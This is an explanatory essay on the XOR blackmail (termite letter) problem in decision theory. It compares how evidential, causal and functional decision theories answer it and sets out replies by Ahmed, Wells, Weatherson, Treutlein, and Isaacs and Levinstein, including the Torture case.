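The predictor, however, also foresees the machine's experiments. When a letter has come, there has been no disaster if the machine paid as an experiment, and a disaster if it refused as an experiment. Paying therefore seems to prevent disaster every time, and the machine learns to pay. It makes this mistake only because the predictor can predict its acts better than it can. If the predictor could foresee the machine's general habits but not its experiments, an experimental payment would not be evidence that there was no disaster, and the machine would learn to refuse.

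The result also depends on how the machine decides when to experiment. Suppose it does the opposite whenever it becomes too sure of what it is about to do, and disasters are much rarer than the resulting experiments. If it often paid, most letters would come because it was going to pay, so a letter would make it nearly certain that it would pay, and the rule would then make it refuse. In the long run it refuses almost every time, but only because it keeps becoming too confident that it will pay.

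It is debatable whether a machine that learns to pay in this way still follows CDT. It compares acts by what happens when it intervenes, as CDT requires, but it has concluded that paying affects whether the disaster occurs, and no physical process gives paying that effect. The homeowner avoids this error because she knows how termites get into houses, so she does not have to infer it from her dealings with the predictor. The machine could have corrected its error by also counting the occasions when no letter came, since disasters are equally common whether it is disposed to pay or to refuse.

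## How defenders of evidential decision theory reply

### Payers with letters are richer

A defender of EDT can accept that it recommends paying and say that paying is right. In *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), Arif Ahmed argues that people decide better if they think about what their choices reveal instead of what they cause. If a homeowner has received the letter, paying would reveal that her house is sound.

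Defenders of evidential decision theory can point to results. They have long taunted two-boxers in Newcomb's problem with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument by Ahmed and Huw Price: one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers, everyone can foresee this, and so causal decision theory commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. The argument seems to carry over to the letter, since among homeowners who receive it, those who pay foreseeably do far better than those who refuse.

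Across all homeowners, however, those who would pay lose $990 more on average than those who would refuse. Newcomb's problem has no such conflict, because everyone in it chooses between the boxes and there is only one group to average over. In the termite case, only some homeowners get a letter, and who gets one depends partly on what they would do with it. A defender of EDT has to explain why only the homeowners who get a letter should count, and her best answer is that nobody else has a decision to make.

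In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells gives a reason to reject that answer. He holds that comparing people's wealth tells us who chose rationally only if they had equal opportunities. In his example, Bluecomb, an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who always takes one box grows rich, while a green-eyed agent who always takes both stays poor. The blue-eyed agent is still foolish, since she leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells says one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are foolish too, and are rich because the predictor rewarded them in advance.

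Wells does not discuss the letter, but his test gives a clear result for it. Among homeowners who receive the letter, all the payers have sound houses and all the refusers have infested ones, so their opportunities are unequal, like those of the blue-eyed and green-eyed agents. Across all homeowners the opportunities are equal, because termites are as common among payers as among refusers. This second comparison therefore passes the test, and payers do worse in it.

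Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the "opportunity defence", the two-boxer's plea that she never had a chance to win more than $1,000. In a Frankfurt case, an agent acts by her own choice while a bystander stands ready to force the same act if she wavers. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that the bystander deprives the agent of opportunities cannot use the opportunity defence. Even if he is right, a critic of paying can still object, without mentioning opportunities, that the payment does not affect the house.

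### A fair game in which followers of EDT lose

Wells also built a problem, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which he thinks followers of EDT end up poorer despite having equal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can choose to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly a waste. A reliable predictor has forecast her choice and set a light according to this table.

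| Contents of the box | He predicts she pays for it | He predicts she takes it free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | On or off at random | On |
| Invoice | Off | On or off at random |

The light has the same effect as the letter. The agent's choice becomes evidence about what is in the box only once she sees the light, because the predictor set it according to both her predicted choice and the box's contents. Suppose he never errs. If the light is on and she pays for the box, it must contain the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice, and her expected gain is about $2,667. So a follower of EDT pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and $4,000 by not paying, so she pays in that case too.

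She can foresee all this, and in Wells's case she can pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. She pays, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed answers that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and says that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents start with different evidence, since each knows which theory she will follow once she sees the light. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this difference spoils the comparison. Weatherson replies that the same difference would spoil the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer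 expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one.

Weatherson offers a game that avoids the objection. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon who cannot see the coin hears her and guesses how it landed, having already predicted what she would say in each case. After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down" because she expects 44 units from it and 34 from "Up". But the demon can then infer heads from "Up", so she gets only 40 units when the coin lands heads. A player who says "Up" however the coin lands, as one version of CDT recommends, gives the demon no information about the coin. After heads she wins 400 units whenever he guesses wrong, and she averages 127 units overall, against 42 for the follower of EDT.

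Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders cannot consistently appeal to average wealth, not that EDT is false. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the follower of EDT would do better on average, though neither theory's advice would change. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because the success does not generalise.

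This weakens both sides' use of averages in the termite case. Payers fare better than refusers among people who get the letter, but that doesn't show that paying is rational, and the extra $990 that payers lose on average doesn't by itself show that it is irrational. Someone who evaluates policies, as followers of FDT do, can still cite the $990 loss, a possibility Weatherson leaves open. Followers of CDT don't need it, because they object that paying has no effect on the termites.

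### Committing before the letter comes

EDT itself recommends being a refuser, provided the homeowner can choose before any letter comes. If the chance of termites is 1%, a follower of EDT who expects to pay if a letter comes would therefore pay a trustee up to $990 to control her money and ignore the predictor. She would pay the same amount for a filter that destroyed his letters unread.

The agent's commitment has to be one she can't break. If she only resolves not to pay, she will pay once she has the letter, because paying would then be strong evidence that her house has no termites.

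Some philosophers hold that a theory is not at fault if it causes trouble only for people who cannot bind themselves in advance. Wells rejects this "Binding Principle" because followers of CDT who cannot bind themselves still do better in his problem than followers of EDT, so the lack of a binding device cannot explain the difference. He accepts a weaker principle, which excuses a theory only if every other theory needs a binding device to avoid the same trouble. This principle does not excuse EDT in XOR Blackmail, since followers of CDT and FDT refuse to pay even without a binding device.

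A defender could instead change the theory so that it needs no device. The online essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes ordinary, or "updateful", EDT from an updateless version. Like a follower of FDT, an updateless follower of EDT judges policies by her prior beliefs, so she refuses to pay even after receiving the letter.

On this view, the mistake is updating on the letter, and EDT's way of evaluating acts can stay. But refusing to update has drawbacks in other problems, such as Counterfactual Mugging. There, a predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks for $100. If it had landed tails, he would have given $10,000 to anyone he predicted would pay after heads. An updateless agent pays after seeing heads, for the sake of a prize she knows she cannot get. The essay favors committing to pay beforehand if possible, but finds no reason for an uncommitted agent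 to pay once the coin has landed heads, since the world in which it landed tails "simply doesn't exist".

Wells gives a similar example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An updateless agent looks and takes only that box, even on the rare occasions when it is empty, which Wells calls insane. An ordinary follower of EDT would not take only an empty box, but if the predictor were 90% reliable, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes.

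Making EDT updateless also does not stop it from managing the news in general. Suppose careless people neglect their houses and also ignore letters, so that termites infest 2% of refusers' houses and 1% of payers'. Being a refuser is bad news even before any letter arrives. Unless the homeowner already knows how careless she is, as the tickle defence would require, an updateless follower of EDT compares an expected loss of $20,000 from refusing with $10,990 from paying, and adopts the policy of paying. Updatelessness works on the original letter only because termites there are equally common in both groups.

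### The homeowner who may be a simulation

Defenders of EDT can reach the updateless answer without changing the theory. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (the title refers to the stock-trading version of the case), starts from the idea that a predictor may forecast what people will do by simulating them. If a simulated agent could tell that she was simulated, the simulation would be useless as a forecast. So anyone facing such a predictor should be unsure whether she is the real agent or the simulated one, and Treutlein says this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless".

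Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of the homeowner, always shows it the letter, and then decides whether to write to the real homeowner. Suppose also that the simulated homeowner cares about the real house and the real money. Then a homeowner who sees the letter can no longer infer that a real letter exists, because she may be the simulation, and her answer may determine whether the predictor writes.

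EDT's recommendation now depends on how she should adjust her beliefs when she does not know which observer she is. Under one rule, she excludes only the worlds in which nobody sees what she sees. The simulation sees a letter whether or not there are termites, so she excludes nothing, and the chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does. Her expected losses are then the same as before any letter came, so she refuses to pay.

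Another rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives a world more weight the more observers in it see what she sees. If she is a payer, two observers see the letter when the house is sound, and only the simulation sees it when there are termites. If she is a refuser, the numbers are reversed. Her probability of termites is therefore

pay: (0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2) ≈ 0.50%

refuse: (0.01 × 2) ÷ (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 1.98%

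Her expected loss is about $6,020 if she pays and $19,802 if she refuses, so she still pays. More simulations would weaken the effect, because one real letter matters less among many simulated ones. With these figures, she starts to refuse when the predictor runs 20 simulations.

The same idea works more easily in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an essay posted online, points out that an agent who may be the simulation can make the real payoff a thousand times larger by taking one box. Even a small chance of being simulated justifies doing so. With the letter, by contrast, a simulated homeowner who refuses to pay can save the real one at most $1,000, and the good news from paying can easily outweigh this.

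A predictor doesn't have to simulate anyone. The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's version has the system's source code, and might work out its response by proving something about the program instead of running it. Another predictor might know the homeowner's character well. If EDT's defenders have only the simulation reply, the homeowner should refuse to pay a predictor who simulates her but pay an equally accurate one who doesn't, even though paying does nothing about the termites in either case.

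### Whether the problem is fair

Some defenders object that the letter targets followers of EDT, and that any theory looks bad if someone sets out to punish its followers. A bandit who robbed only followers of CDT would make them poor without showing that they reason badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a bandit proves nothing. They count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, and not on how she reaches her decision. The letter passes this test, because the predictor would take $1,000 just as readily from a follower of CDT who paid by mistake, and would get nothing from a follower of EDT whose trustee refused. He may well choose to write to followers of EDT because they pay, but then he is choosing them for what they would do, as any swindler does.

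A defender might concede that the problem is fair and still say that it is rational to pay, although it would be better to be someone who refuses. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, and gives blackmail as an example. This position is coherent, but two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem, so a follower of EDT who adopts it can no longer object to two-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

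### Torture

Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their own case, Torture, in which the only predictor is the agent himself, John. Kidnappers toss a fair coin out of John's sight. They will free him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, with a 90% chance of green if the coin landed heads and a 90% chance of red if it landed tails. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he will decide the same way whenever he sees red, and he now sees red.

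If John is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be in either of two sequences. In one, the light is red twice, but the second flash is not evidence because he rigged it, so the chance of torture is 90%. In the other, the light is green and then red, and the two flashes cancel, so the chance is 50%. Since he doesn't know which sequence he is in, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%. A follower of EDT therefore pays. Followers of CDT and FDT keep the dollar, because paying cannot change how the coin landed.

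This calculation relies on a disputed assumption about self-locating belief, or belief about where or when one is in the world. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, self-locating information cannot change an agent's beliefs about what the world is like. From seeing red now, John would learn only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture would then be about 84% whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

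Most philosophers reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version that does not depend on it. A second coin determines whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. The probability of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he does not, and they say these figures hold on all the major views. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

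Torture also reverses the argument from wealth. The kidnappers torture payers as often as non-payers, and payers are a dollar or two poorer. Payers are tortured less often per red light only because they have bought more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that warns of migraines to send false warnings as well, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT would not recommend buying this service in advance, but it would recommend paying now if doing so were evidence of having already bought it.

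Isaacs and Levinstein also prefer Torture to the letter as a counterexample to evidential decision theory, because in Torture John directly interferes with a signal to get better news. They admit that requiring ratification would plausibly stop John from paying. The letter is stronger in this respect, because the homeowner's decision to pay meets that requirement.

Ahmed disputes the charge that EDT recommends behaving like an ostrich. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he holds that the phrase has several senses, some of which apply to every standard theory and some of which do not apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve it for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, since having taken it is no evidence that things are going well. The homeowner does not behave like an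 ostrich by this definition either. If the predictor is infallible and she pays, her belief that she has no termites is true and she has good evidence for it. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and do not insist on a definition. They object that John pays money and gets only good news in return.
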